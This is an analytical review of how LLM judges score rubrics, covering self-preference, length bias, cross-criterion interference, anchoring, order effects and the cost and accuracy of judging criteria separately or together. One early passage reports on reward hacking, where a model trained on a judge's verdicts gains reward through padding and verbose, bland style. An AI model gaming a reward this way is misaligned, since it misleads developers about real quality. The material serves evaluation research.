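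The exam study covered only two model families, too few to rule out self-preference in judges generally, since several of the 12 judges in the larger study showed little or none. It also compared average scores, which can make a bias look small. The exam answers earned about 0.87 of full marks, which left only 0.13 for a judge to award by mistake. If a judge passed 13 percentage points more of its own failures, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the programming tests, the average score it gave its own answers would rise by only about 0.017.

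### Length when verdicts become rewards

A small length effect matters more when a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts. If padding makes every criterion two percentage points more likely to pass, the expected reward also rises by two points, because averaging does not remove a shift that all verdicts share. Training would favour padding for as long as padding raised the reward.

Responses can also grow longer during training without such a bias, because a model that learns to cover more of the rubric will often write more, for the same reason that longer exam answers scored higher on a given question. To tell the difference, a developer would have to compare the judge's verdicts with independent ones during training. If the judge's pass rate rose from 50 to 75 percent while the rate under careful human checking rose from 50 to 60, 15 points of the judge's increase would not reflect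 real improvement. To estimate how much of that came from length, the developer could pad early responses to the length of later ones, without adding content, and judge them again.

The evidence on training is indirect. Feuer and colleagues (2024) describe a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that ranked above GPT-4 on Arena-Hard-Auto by giving verbose, didactic and politely bland responses. They call this "stylistic reward hacking", but the benchmark used pairwise preferences rather than rubric rewards. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make models exploit rubric rewards sooner and to make training stall or deteriorate faster, but they did not test this and leave it as a question for future work.

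## Experiments that change the other criteria in the prompt

Researchers can also keep the response and one criterion the same and change the rest of the rubric. Suppose a judge has scored the seasons answer on "The answer contains no factual error". A developer then adds a criterion about spelling, or moves the factual criterion from third place to first. The claim about Sydney is still false, so the verdict on the factual criterion should stay the same.

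An ideal judge therefore satisfies a simple invariance. Write *M*(*c*, *R*)[*r*] for the verdict that judge *M* gives on criterion *r* when it scores conversation *c* against rubric *R*. Then

*M*(*c*, *R*)[*r*] = *M*(*c*, *R*′)[*r*] for all rubrics *R* and *R*′ that contain *r*

One of the two rubrics can contain only *r*, so the condition also covers comparisons between judging *r* alone and judging it with other criteria. Testing the condition doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts, because the response is the same on both sides of the equation.

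### Four tests for rubric interference

The formula comes from *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent. They call a violation of the invariance rubric interference, and describe four operations that can reveal it:

- Expansion compares the isolated verdict on a criterion with the joint verdict.
- Subsetting compares the verdicts on a criterion in a small rubric and in a larger one that contains the small one.
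- Reordering keeps the same criteria and shuffles them.
- Noise injection adds criteria from unrelated conversations. A rubric for the seasons answer might gain "warns the patient not to combine the two medicines".

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. HealthBench has medical conversations with an average of 11.5 yes/no criteria each, and the judge saw at most ten per conversation. ResearchQA has scientific questions with up to eight criteria each, and FLASK has general instructions that all use the same three criteria. ResearchQA and FLASK both use five-level scores. Each test set held only a tenth of the data, about 50 conversations for HealthBench, 100 questions for ResearchQA and 174 instructions for FLASK.

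These are the results for Qwen3-32B. The first figure in each cell is the share of criteria on which the verdicts agreed, and the second is the share of conversations in which they agreed on every criterion.

| Comparison | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated and joint | 88.7%, 36% | 72.0%, 25% | 70.1%, 41% |
| Different orders | 90.0%, 42% | 74.0%, 22% | 70.3%, 45% |
| With and without unrelated criteria | 89.2%, 42% | 72.6%, 20% | 69.4%, 43% |

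Reordering the criteria provides the cleanest evidence, because it keeps both the criteria and the task the same. About 30 percent of the FLASK scores differed between orders. Adding criteria also affects how much the judge writes about each one, since a judge that has to cover ten criteria in one reply writes less about each. Qwen3-32B's joint replies on HealthBench averaged 466 tokens for the whole rubric, so some verdicts may have changed because the analysis behind them was shorter.

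All three changes disturbed the verdicts to a similar degree, so the content of the other criteria may matter less than the fact that the prompt changed. Adding neutral text of the same length would help to tell these explanations apart, but none of the four operations does this.

Agreement between isolated and joint verdicts on HealthBench rose from 81.9 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model to 88.7 percent for the largest, but on ResearchQA it fell from 77.4 to 72.0 percent. Letting Qwen3-14B reason at length before giving its scores made little difference on ResearchQA, where agreement was 76.5 percent with longer reasoning and 76.8 percent without it. All four models are small by current standards, so the size of the effect in the strongest judges remains unknown.

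### How 89 percent agreement becomes 36 percent

Qwen3-32B's two HealthBench figures look hard to reconcile. Isolated and joint verdicts agreed on 88.7 percent of criteria, but matched completely in only 36 percent of conversations. Scattered changes are enough to produce this gap. If each verdict independently has a 0.887 chance of staying the same, the chance that all ten do is

0.887¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

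Some conversations have fewer criteria, and one with five has a 0.55 chance of matching completely, so an overall figure of 36 percent is unsurprising. If the changes had been concentrated in a few conversations, many more of the others would have matched completely.

The researchers also compared the modes on subsets of a fixed size, which is a better test of whether the changes are independent. With eight HealthBench criteria, the modes agreed 88.4 percent of the time. If the changes were independent, 37 percent of the subsets (0.884⁸) would match on all eight criteria, and 35 percent did.

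The changes were more concentrated in certain conversations on ResearchQA. With eight criteria, agreement was 76.0 percent, so if the changes were independent, all eight scores would match in only 11 percent of conversations. They matched in 21.6 percent. This could be because something influenced all the scores for a response, or because some responses were easier to score than others.

Random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement. When the researchers repeated an evaluation with different random seeds, every model agreed with itself on at least 98 percent of verdicts. At that rate, about 82 percent of conversations with ten criteria would get the same verdict on all ten. The main tests also used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, so there was little randomness. The repeated runs used identical prompts, so they don't measure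 how easily a trivial change to the prompt would alter a verdict.

### Interference in longer rubrics

If each additional criterion can disturb the others, longer rubrics should show more interference, and on ResearchQA they did. The average difference between Qwen3-32B's isolated and joint scores was 0.203 points with two criteria, 0.335 with four and 0.362 with eight. Most of the increase came between two and four criteria.

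The eight-criterion result is based on fewer conversations, because only some questions have that many criteria. The shares of fully matched conversations with eight criteria are all multiples of 1/37, which suggests there were 37 conversations. Part of the increase may come from the change in which conversations were compared.

HealthBench shows no comparable trend for this model. Agreement was 89.5 percent with two criteria, 88.2 percent with four and 88.4 percent with eight. The share of subsets in which every verdict matched fell from 80 to 35 percent, but this share falls whenever more verdicts have to match, even if each one is equally stable. It is therefore a poor measure of whether interference grows with the number of criteria.

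The researchers looked for a mechanism in the model's attention, which is how it weights earlier tokens when producing the next one. They tested Qwen3-14B on ten ResearchQA conversations. While writing its analysis of the second criterion, the model gave 16.8 percent of its measured attention to its analysis of the first. Across all pairs, while analyzing one criterion, it gave an average of 3.9 percent to each of the other analyses and 1.8 percent to the text of each of the other criteria in the prompt.

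The attention weights suggest that the judge's own earlier comments may interfere more than the list of criteria does. Attention weights are weak evidence of influence, though, because a model can attend to a passage without the passage changing its verdict. A stronger test would replace the first analysis with a more favourable one and check whether the second score rose.

### Shifts in opposite directions

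One FLASK example shows that interference can take a different form from a halo effect. The task was to fill in the term for managing ethical issues through policies and programmes, and the response proposed "business ethics management" without a proper citation. Qwen3-14B gave these scores:

| Criterion | Isolated score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 3 | 4 |
| Factuality | 3 | 2 |
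| Readability | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The written analyses changed along with the scores. In isolation, the judge wrote that the concept was accurate but lacked support, whereas in joint judging it wrote that the response provided no factual evidence at all.

The comprehension and factuality scores, which had been equal, moved apart in the joint call. If a halo effect had raised the comprehension score, the factuality score should have risen too, or at least stayed close to it. A possible explanation is contrast, a form of rubric interference other than a halo effect, in which a judge that has scored one criterion leniently scores the next more strictly, or gives it a different score to make the two verdicts look distinct.

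These shifts of +1 and −1 cancel in the total, unlike the shared error *h* that a halo adds, so only someone who uses the separate scores would notice them.

The example is not typical. The total was the same in both modes for 43.7 percent of FLASK responses, but in 41 percent all three scores were also the same, so score changes cancelled out exactly in only about 3 percent.

In the paper, each score changed by 0.441 points on average, ignoring direction. If all the changes within a response had gone the same way, the total of its three scores would have changed by an average of 1.32 points (3 × 0.441). The average change was 1.21, so opposite shifts cancelled less than a tenth of the movement. Many responses had only one changed score, which leaves nothing to cancel, but the figures still suggest that scores on the same response moved together more often than apart. The joint prompt could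 be strengthening or weakening a halo effect, or it may make the judge stricter or more lenient in general.

### Earlier scores as anchors

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) looked for anchoring, in which a number already seen pulls later estimates towards it. GPT-4 scored SummEval's news summaries from 1 to 10 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one output. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts' scores on the same two criteria.

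The gap is striking, but it may partly reflect the range of scores. The experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. GPT-4 used low consistency scores much more often. The study also reports no matching correlation from isolated judging, which is needed to establish how much of the 0.979 is due to the shared output. Hu and colleagues had found unusually high correlations on the same summaries when GPT-3.5 scored one quality at a time.

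The second part of the study is an experiment in which Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence from first to second, third and fourth place in GPT-3.5's output and measured how well its coherence scores matched the experts'. Kendall's tau was 0.400 in first place, 0.391 in second, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in fourth. Agreement was lower in the later positions, as anchoring would predict, but the decline was small and uneven. Anchoring also implies that the coherence scores moved towards the scores before them, which a drop in agreement with experts does not show.

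Based on this, Stureborg and colleagues advise asking the judge to score one quality per output. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses isolated judging in its main runs partly because of this advice.

A randomised experiment supports the general idea that a score in the prompt can affect the next one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a score supposedly left by an earlier judge but actually drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. Seven of the models gave lower scores in this condition.

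The number may not be the only cause, because the prompt also gained a field about the revision attempt. More importantly, the false score was for the same text and the same overall question, so a judge had some reason to consider it, but it has much less reason to let a coherence score affect a consistency score. To test anchoring between criteria directly, researchers could stop a joint judgment after the first verdict, replace that verdict at random and let the judge continue. If later verdicts followed the replacement, the earlier score itself would be the cause.

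### The order of the criteria

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, measured how much a criterion's score depends on its place in the list of criteria. Six open-weight judges from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families scored 96 stories on six criteria each and 400 SummEval summaries on four, without giving explanations.

Each judge scored every text with the criteria listed in several orders, chosen so that each criterion appeared in each position equally often. With four criteria, the orders are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, plus the same four rotations of the reversed list. If order doesn't affect the scores, a criterion's average score should be the same in every position.

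A criterion's position in the prompt had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. The gap between a criterion's highest and lowest average score across positions, averaged over the criteria, ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap for a single criterion was 0.80 points, from Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval.

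These are shifts in averages over whole datasets. If a developer always lists the criteria in the same order, the shift mostly cancels when comparing two responses, as constant leniency does. It does not cancel if the order varies between responses or if a criterion has a fixed pass mark. Responses that would have passed such a criterion could fail it if moving it down the list lowers its score by half a point.

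Averages also can't show whether the order matters more for some responses than for others, which would affect rankings. Agreement with human scores gives some indication. Xu and colleagues averaged each judge's scores over different orders and compared this with the average over the same number of runs in one fixed order. Varying the order gave a higher correlation with human scores in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.006 to 0.090, and the improvement was statistically significant in six. Some of the improvement may come from finer scores rather than less order bias. If a judge almost always gives the same whole number when the order is fixed, the average stays at or near that number, whereas scores of 3, 4 and 4 from different orders average to 3.67 and can separate responses that would otherwise tie.

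### The order of the score levels

Papers also use "rubric order" to mean the order of the score descriptions within one criterion, which may run from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compared ascending, descending and random orders with five judges on four datasets.

The effect depended strongly on the judge. On Vicuna Bench, a set of chatbot questions, the rank correlation between Qwen3-8B's scores and reference scores from GPT-4.1 was 0.664 with the ascending order, 0.550 with the descending order and 0.514 with the random one. GPT-4o's correlations were 0.686, 0.673 and 0.670, respectively. On some datasets, GPT-4o agreed with human scores slightly better when the order was descending, so the conventional ascending order is not always the most accurate.

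Xu and colleagues examined the same question by counting how often a judge picked the level in each position. With five levels in balanced orders, a judge that ignored position would choose each one 20 percent of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B instead favored the first position, choosing it 27.8 percent of the time.

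This bias occurs when the prompt contains only one criterion, so it isn't rubric interference, and isolated judging doesn't remove it. It also complicates comparisons between isolated and joint judging if the isolated prompt describes every score level and the joint prompt gives only a range, as in Xu and colleagues' prompts. A difference in scores could then come from the score descriptions rather than the other criteria.

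### Human raters and the order of criteria

The order of criteria can affect people too, although the best direct evidence is modest. In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, Kim (2020) had 11 newly trained Korean raters score 30 essays by learners of English for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. Each rater used the standard order (the one above), its reverse and a random order, with at least a week between them. They saw one criterion at a time and could not go back to change a score.

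The average correlation between criteria was 0.76 in the standard order, 0.79 in the reverse order and 0.74 in the random order. Kim also measured how clearly the raters separated the criteria by difficulty, using an index on which higher values mean clearer separation. The values were 4.68, 4.36 and 6.44, respectively. Kim concluded that the group showed no sizeable halo effect under any order, and that random order reduced it slightly.

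Kim's explanation depends on which criteria are next to each other. Content and organisation are similar, as are vocabulary and language use. Both the standard order and its reverse keep each of these pairs together, so an impression formed on one criterion can easily carry over to the other. With four criteria, a random order separates any given pair only half the time, which may be one reason the effect was small.

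The difficulty index is only indirect evidence about halo. Raters might consistently score organisation lower than vocabulary, and so separate the two by difficulty, while still letting their impression of an essay raise or lower both scores. The correlations are more direct evidence, but with 30 essays, a difference of 0.02 between the standard and random orders is too small to support a firm conclusion.

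The difference was larger between the trainees and the four experienced teachers who had scored the essays first. The teachers rated only one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions, and their scores for content and organisation correlated at 0.61, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for the trainees. For content and language use, the correlations were 0.29 for the teachers and 0.64 to 0.74 for the trainees. Separating the criteria may have lowered the teachers' correlations, but the teachers were also more experienced, so we can't tell from Kim's design which difference mattered.

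### The isolated verdict as a reference

Most of these tests measure consistency without establishing which verdict is correct. The expansion test uses the isolated verdict as the reference and counts every joint verdict that differs from it as interference, even if the isolated verdict is wrong. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* acknowledges that isolation is "not infallible" and that related criteria may sometimes provide useful context. Its training method teaches a judge to reproduce its isolated verdicts in joint judging, so the judge could also learn to reproduce the errors in those verdicts.

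Suppose the seasons rubric included a vague criterion, "The explanation is complete". A judge scoring that criterion alone might pass the answer because it gives a cause and an example. If the prompt also included a criterion about the distance theory, the judge might fail the same answer for not addressing this common mistake. The change violates the invariance, but it may bring the verdict closer to what the rubric's author meant. It would be better to state the requirement in the criterion itself, so that the verdict no longer depends on the other criteria.

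A judge that answers yes to every criterion also satisfies the invariance, so stable verdicts may reflect the same insensitivity to the criterion that Bagaria and colleagues found in their judge.

For yes/no criteria, the accuracy of isolated and joint judging can differ by at most the rate at which their verdicts disagree. When two verdicts disagree, exactly one is correct. Suppose the two modes disagree on 11 of 100 criteria, close to Qwen3-32B's rate on HealthBench. If the isolated verdict is correct in all 11 cases, isolated judging is 11 percentage points more accurate. If it is correct in six and the joint verdict in five, the difference is one point, although the amount of interference is the same. Telling these cases apart requires independent verdicts on the criteria where the modes disagree.

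## Comparisons of one criterion per call with the whole rubric at once

Researchers recommend isolated judging more often than any other remedy for cross-criterion leakage. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source evaluation framework of the same name that uses isolated judging by default. With *M* criteria and *N* judge models, the framework makes *N* × *M* separate calls.

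Each call for a yes/no criterion contains the criterion, a note on whether it describes something desirable or undesirable, and the whole response. The judge answers "met", "unmet" or, in rare cases, "cannot assess", and cites text from the response in a short explanation. The default prompt also includes the instruction "Do not let overall submission quality influence your judgment."

Separate calls keep the other criteria and earlier verdicts from influencing a verdict, but the rest of the response and its surface features can still influence it. The only safeguard against that is the instruction in the prompt. A similar instruction made little difference in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where leakage occurred even though each prompt contained only one criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their framework does not specifically protect against a preference for longer responses.

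Their tests also don't show how much isolated judging helps, because none included joint judging for comparison. They tried shuffled answer options, example verdicts and panels of judges on 80 chatbot conversations. These conversations would suit that comparison, because some were designed to combine good and bad qualities, such as natural writing and a factual error. A judge that rates both qualities by its overall impression will get at least one of them wrong.

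### Residual correlation with separate calls

Sunkavalli tested directly whether separate calls reduce halo. Six low-cost judges from the essay audit rescored 125 of the Portuguese essays with one call for each of the five competencies, 3,750 calls in all. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges had lower correlations than before.

If the residual correlation equaled the error correlation *r* in the formula for the effective number of criteria, five scores from a joint call would be worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.31), or about 2.2 independent scores, and five from separate calls would be worth about 3.0. The two correlations actually differ, because the residuals exclude any halo that all the judges share.

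The remaining 0.16 could be a halo from the essay as a whole or real correlation between competencies, which a model with a single number for essay quality cannot represent. Scoring each criterion in a separate call would not remove either.

Random noise may explain part of the drop in correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. A random fluctuation in a joint call can affect all five scores together, whereas scores from separate calls fluctuate independently. This independent noise lowers the correlation between scores even if the halo effect stays the same. To explain the whole drop, additional noise would have to make up about half the variance of the residuals from separate calls (0.16/0.31 = 0.52).

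That is a lot, but the judges were fairly noisy. In the main audit, differences between repeated runs made up about a third of the variance that remained in total scores after accounting for the essay, the essay topic and the judge's severity. Repeating the separate calls and averaging the results would show how much of the improvement remains.

Sunkavalli added this test after the registered analyses and labels it exploratory. It covered one rubric and only low-cost judges, whose replies were too short for reasoning. Some of the more expensive judges had less room to improve, because two Claude Sonnet models already had residual correlations of 0.15 when they scored the whole rubric at once. Still, this is the most direct evidence that separate calls reduce the correlation between a judge's errors.

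### Accuracy on nine sets of human labels

Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares the accuracy of LLM judges when they score one criterion per call and when they score the whole rubric at once. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their vendors' faster, cheaper ranges. They gave 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 texts, drawn from seven benchmarks and divided into nine sets. Both modes used the same criteria, answer options and model settings, and the whole-rubric prompts still asked for a separate verdict and explanation on each criterion.

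Accuracy here is the share of verdicts that exactly match the human label. Three judges and nine sets give 27 comparisons, and four of them showed a significant difference before correction for the number of tests:

| Judge | Texts | Accuracy with isolated judging | Change with joint judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | ELLIPSE (essays by learners of English) | 14.1% | +5.9 points |
| Gemini | ELLIPSE | 29.8% | +6.1 points |
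| Luna | LFQA (answers to questions from a Reddit forum) | 71.6% | −5.3 points |
| Gemini | HelpSteer2 (replies from AI assistants) | 54.6% | −4.5 points |

With 27 tests at the 5 percent level, one or two would look significant by chance. Only the two gains on ELLIPSE remained significant after the main correction. Gemini's loss on HelpSteer2 and Luna's loss on LFQA did not, though Luna's remained significant after correction in an alternative test that counted how many texts favoured each mode.

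Most of the other comparisons showed little difference. In 16 of the 27, the researchers could rule out a change of more than five points in either direction, and another seven were inconclusive. When they pooled all the sets except ELLIPSE, joint judging changed accuracy by −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, none distinguishable from zero.

### Why accuracy does not measure leakage

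On the ELLIPSE essays, both judges were less severe in joint judging than in isolated judging, which can raise accuracy without any change in how well they separate the criteria. Luna's scores averaged 1.28 levels below the human labels in isolated judging and 1.05 below in joint judging. Gemini's went from 0.77 to 0.67 below. The ELLIPSE result therefore doesn't show that joint judging causes less leakage.

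Suppose people give three essays 3, 4 and 5 for syntax, and a judge gives them 2, 3 and 4. The judge's accuracy is zero, although it ranked the essays perfectly. If it adds one level to every score on every criterion, its accuracy rises to 100 percent, but the correlations between its criterion scores stay the same. DeepSeek's results also fit this explanation, because it became slightly more severe in joint judging and its accuracy on ELLIPSE did not improve.

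The labels also reward leniency. Almost half of them (46.8 percent) fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up.

Luna's gain was uneven across the qualities scored:

| Quality | Accuracy with isolated judging | Accuracy with joint judging |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 44.6% | 32.6% |
| Syntax | 13.2% | 30.6% |
| Vocabulary | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Phraseology | 7.8% | 19.4% |

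A general increase in the scores could produce this pattern if Luna's cohesion scores were already about right and the others were too low. Leakage could also produce it if the joint prompt pulled Luna's scores for different qualities towards a common level. The three low scores would then have risen towards the human labels and cohesion would have fallen away from them, with a net gain in overall accuracy. Comparing the average cohesion score in each mode would help to distinguish these explanations, because a general increase should raise it under the joint prompt and leakage should lower it.

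Halo in the human labels can also distort the comparison. Suppose an essay deserves a 4 for organisation and a 2 for grammar, but the raters give it a 4 and a 3 because they admire its argument. A judge without a halo gives the correct scores but matches only one of the two labels, while a judge with the same halo as the raters matches both. If isolated judging reduces the judge's halo, the improvement in its scores can therefore lower its measured accuracy.

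Many verdicts can also change while accuracy stays stable. Luna's verdicts differed between the two modes 24.3 percent of the time, Gemini's 11.6 percent and DeepSeek's 22.6 percent. Some of this is ordinary variation, because when the researchers repeated identical joint requests for a tenth of the texts, 13.8, 7.4 and 12.1 percent of the verdicts changed, respectively. On those texts, changing the mode altered more verdicts than repeating the request did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The isolated and joint runs were eight days apart, so changes to the models or their servers may account for a little of this gap.

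*Judged in Company* (2026) found the same problem when judges graded several texts in one prompt. Between 11 and 22 percent of decisions depended on which texts shared the prompt, but the changes in accuracy would have passed most validation checks. For larger models judging whether comments were harmful, one measure of accuracy improved when comments shared a prompt. When these models graded comments one at a time, they gave many the same grade, and ties lower the score on this measure.

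As a control, an earlier run of the same experiment made a trivial change, renaming the keys, which altered only 0.9 to 3.2 percent of decisions. Putting several comments in one prompt changed 13 to 21 percent, much more than the models' general sensitivity to wording would explain. The experiment varied the accompanying texts, not the criteria, so the figures may not carry over to rubrics.

To compare leakage when a judge scores one criterion per call and when it scores the whole rubric at once, a researcher could damage one quality of a response and have the judge score the original and the damaged version both ways. If scores on unrelated criteria drop when each is judged alone, the drop must come from the response, and any additional drop when they are judged together must come from the shared prompt. Wu and Aji ran a similar experiment on length, and long answers had a smaller advantage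 on accuracy with separate prompts than with a single one.

### Smaller judges and longer material

Other comparisons from 2026 generally favour isolated judging, but by very different amounts. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well judges check instruction-following criteria, found isolated judging more accurate than judging the whole checklist at once. The paper attributes this to judges being more likely to miss criteria when they check many in one pass. This would be rubric interference, but it can happen without a halo effect.

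*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that joint judging reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. If the settings were independent and the two modes equally accurate, a split at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 7 percent of the time, so the count alone is only moderate evidence that joint judging is less accurate.

In that study, the effect of joint judging depended on the judge's size. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a very small model, gave more yes verdicts in joint judging at every position in the rubric, with a much larger increase in the early and middle positions than near the end. Its explanations also matched its verdicts less well. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of yes verdicts changed much less. The researchers found that the choice between joint and separate judging had only a limited effect on downstream results.

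The largest losses come from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). The researchers put two to five criteria in each call and compared the judges' overall scores with those from single-criterion calls. On deep research, where a model searches for sources and writes a report, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On agentic coding, where a model carries out a programming task over many steps, they were far larger:

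| Criteria per call | Seed 2.0 Pro | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −1.9 | −4.9 | −8.9 | −20.0 |
| Three | −11.5 | −19.3 | −27.8 | −25.6 |
| Four | −15.7 | −23.0 | −26.0 | −31.3 |
| Five | −25.8 | −35.4 | −31.6 | −19.7 |

These judges are much larger than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so small size cannot fully explain the losses in joint judging. A likelier cause is the amount of checking that a coding task requires, because a judge with five criteria may search the material less thoroughly for each one. The figures cover a fifth of the benchmark and do not separate this cause from leakage between verdicts, but they are a reason not to assume that results on short texts will hold for long ones.

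### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, recommend giving a judge the whole rubric in one call. They compared five methods:

- The single-rubric method uses one call, which contains the whole rubric and returns one score.
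- Metaprompting has a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- List-of-items uses a separate call for each item, scores it 0 or 1, and adds up the scores.
- Criteria decomposition has a model divide the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, then chooses weights for them by minimising the error on 85 artificial examples.
- DSPy, a program for optimising prompts, searches for the wording with the smallest error on artificial examples.

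They measured each method's average distance from expert scores, relative to the length of the scale. These are averages of their results for five models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and the full-size and mini versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), with lower figures being better:

| Method | PERSUADE (school essays) | HarmBench (harmful requests) | BioTAQ (biology answers) | TwistDNA (records of DNA orders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
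| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.168 | 0.058 |
| Metaprompting | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| List-of-items | Not tested | Not tested | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.156 | 0.257 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DSPy | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.190 |

Criteria decomposition had a larger error than the single rubric for every model on both benchmarks, and on HarmBench its average error was more than twice as large. This is evidence that dividing a judgment into more parts doesn't always improve it. It is only weak evidence about judging criteria in isolation, though, because the method also introduced new criteria and fitted their weights to artificial examples. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights did not suit real responses.

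List-of-items is closer to isolated judging, and its results were mixed. On BioTAQ, where a question can have up to 22 items, it reduced the error for the three smaller models:

| Model | Single rubric | List-of-items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt, while larger ones can handle them. This fits the contrast between Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. But BioTAQ has only 48 responses, so these differences, apart from Haiku's improvement, could easily be due to chance. On TwistDNA, which is scored from 0 to 6, list-of-items had the larger error for all five models, and the average error rose from about 0.35 to 0.55 points.

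The report's headline result, that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric with weaker judges rather than with separate calls. The weaker judges were GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and an early version of Prometheus on HarmBench.

RAND's measure also cannot detect leakage between criteria, because it uses only the total. The PERSUADE experts gave each essay one overall score, so a judge could do well on that benchmark by forming an accurate general impression and ignoring individual qualities. The results are therefore much more relevant to someone who wants an accurate total from one of these older models than to someone who wants to know what a response got wrong.

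### Why five times the requests cost less than twice as much

A common objection to isolated judging is its cost. *RubricEval* describes a trade-off between reliability and efficiency, and notes that some benchmarks and training methods judge whole checklists because it is cheaper. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, isolated judging needed 4.9 times as many requests as joint judging, but the price rose much less:

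| Judge | Joint judging | Isolated judging | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1.01 | $1.84 | 1.82 |
| Gemini | $11.52 | $20.59 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek | $3.40 | $4.18 | 1.23 |

Most of the cost comes from what the judge writes, including its reasoning, and in both modes it writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion. If processing an answer and writing a verdict each cost one cent, isolated judging on five criteria costs ten cents, because the judge processes the answer five times and writes five verdicts. Joint judging costs six cents, because the judge processes the answer only once. Isolated judging therefore takes five times as many requests but costs only 1.67 times as much.

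In the actual runs, the judges wrote about a third less in joint judging, mostly because they reasoned less. Each joint request was longer than an isolated one because it listed all the criteria and described a more complicated reply format, so joint judging reduced the text the judges had to process to about a third rather than a fifth.

Prompt caching further lowered the price of isolated judging. Some providers charge less for the beginning of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text, and every isolated request began with the same instructions. Without this discount, isolated judging with Luna would have cost 2.36 times as much as joint judging. Gemini had no reported caching, and isolated judging with it still cost only 1.79 times as much, so caching is not the main reason the increase was small.

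DeepSeek's low ratio depends partly on which providers ran the model. The researchers used a service that distributes requests among providers with different prices, and the mix of providers changed between the two runs. At DeepSeek's own list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

The discount could have been larger if the requests had put the response before the criterion, because a provider could then have reused the processed response for every criterion. With the criterion first, two calls about the same response began with little shared text beyond the general instructions. Changing the order might also change the verdicts, so a developer who tries this would need to check them.

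The ratio depends on the number of criteria and the length of the response. For Gemini, it was 1.33 on HealthBench conversations, which had two criteria each in this sample, and 2.47 on a set of dialogues with ten criteria each. Longer responses raise the ratio. In the earlier example, if processing the response cost 20 cents and each verdict still cost one, isolated judging would cost 105 cents and joint judging 25, a ratio of 4.2. The extra cost is therefore likely to be highest for material such as long coding records, where joint judging also lost the most accuracy.

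### The case for joint judging

Judging the criteria together costs less, and it can also help the judge assign each fault to the right criterion, because the criteria can clarify one another. In the seasons answer, the mistake about Sydney belongs under criterion 3, "contains no factual error". A judge with only criterion 2, on how the tilt changes the sunlight, might fail the answer on that criterion too, which would be a correlated error. If criterion 3 is also in the prompt, the judge can see that the rubric already covers the mistake and pass the answer on criterion 2.

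The evidence that this happens often is weak. If related criteria usually helped, joint judging should have improved accuracy on most of the nine sets of human labels, but accuracy rose in 13 of the 27 comparisons, fell in 11 and stayed the same in three. The ELLIPSE gains could be an example, since syntax, vocabulary and phraseology overlap and a judge may separate them better when it sees all three, but the change in severity explains the gains at least as well. RAND's TwistDNA results are another possible example, although its single-rubric method returned only a total, without separate verdicts.

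A rubric's author can also write the missing context into the criterion, for example by ending criterion 2 with "ignore errors about particular places". This works when the author can foresee the overlap. It is harder with rubrics that a model writes for each new question, because perhaps nobody reads the criteria together before the judge uses them.

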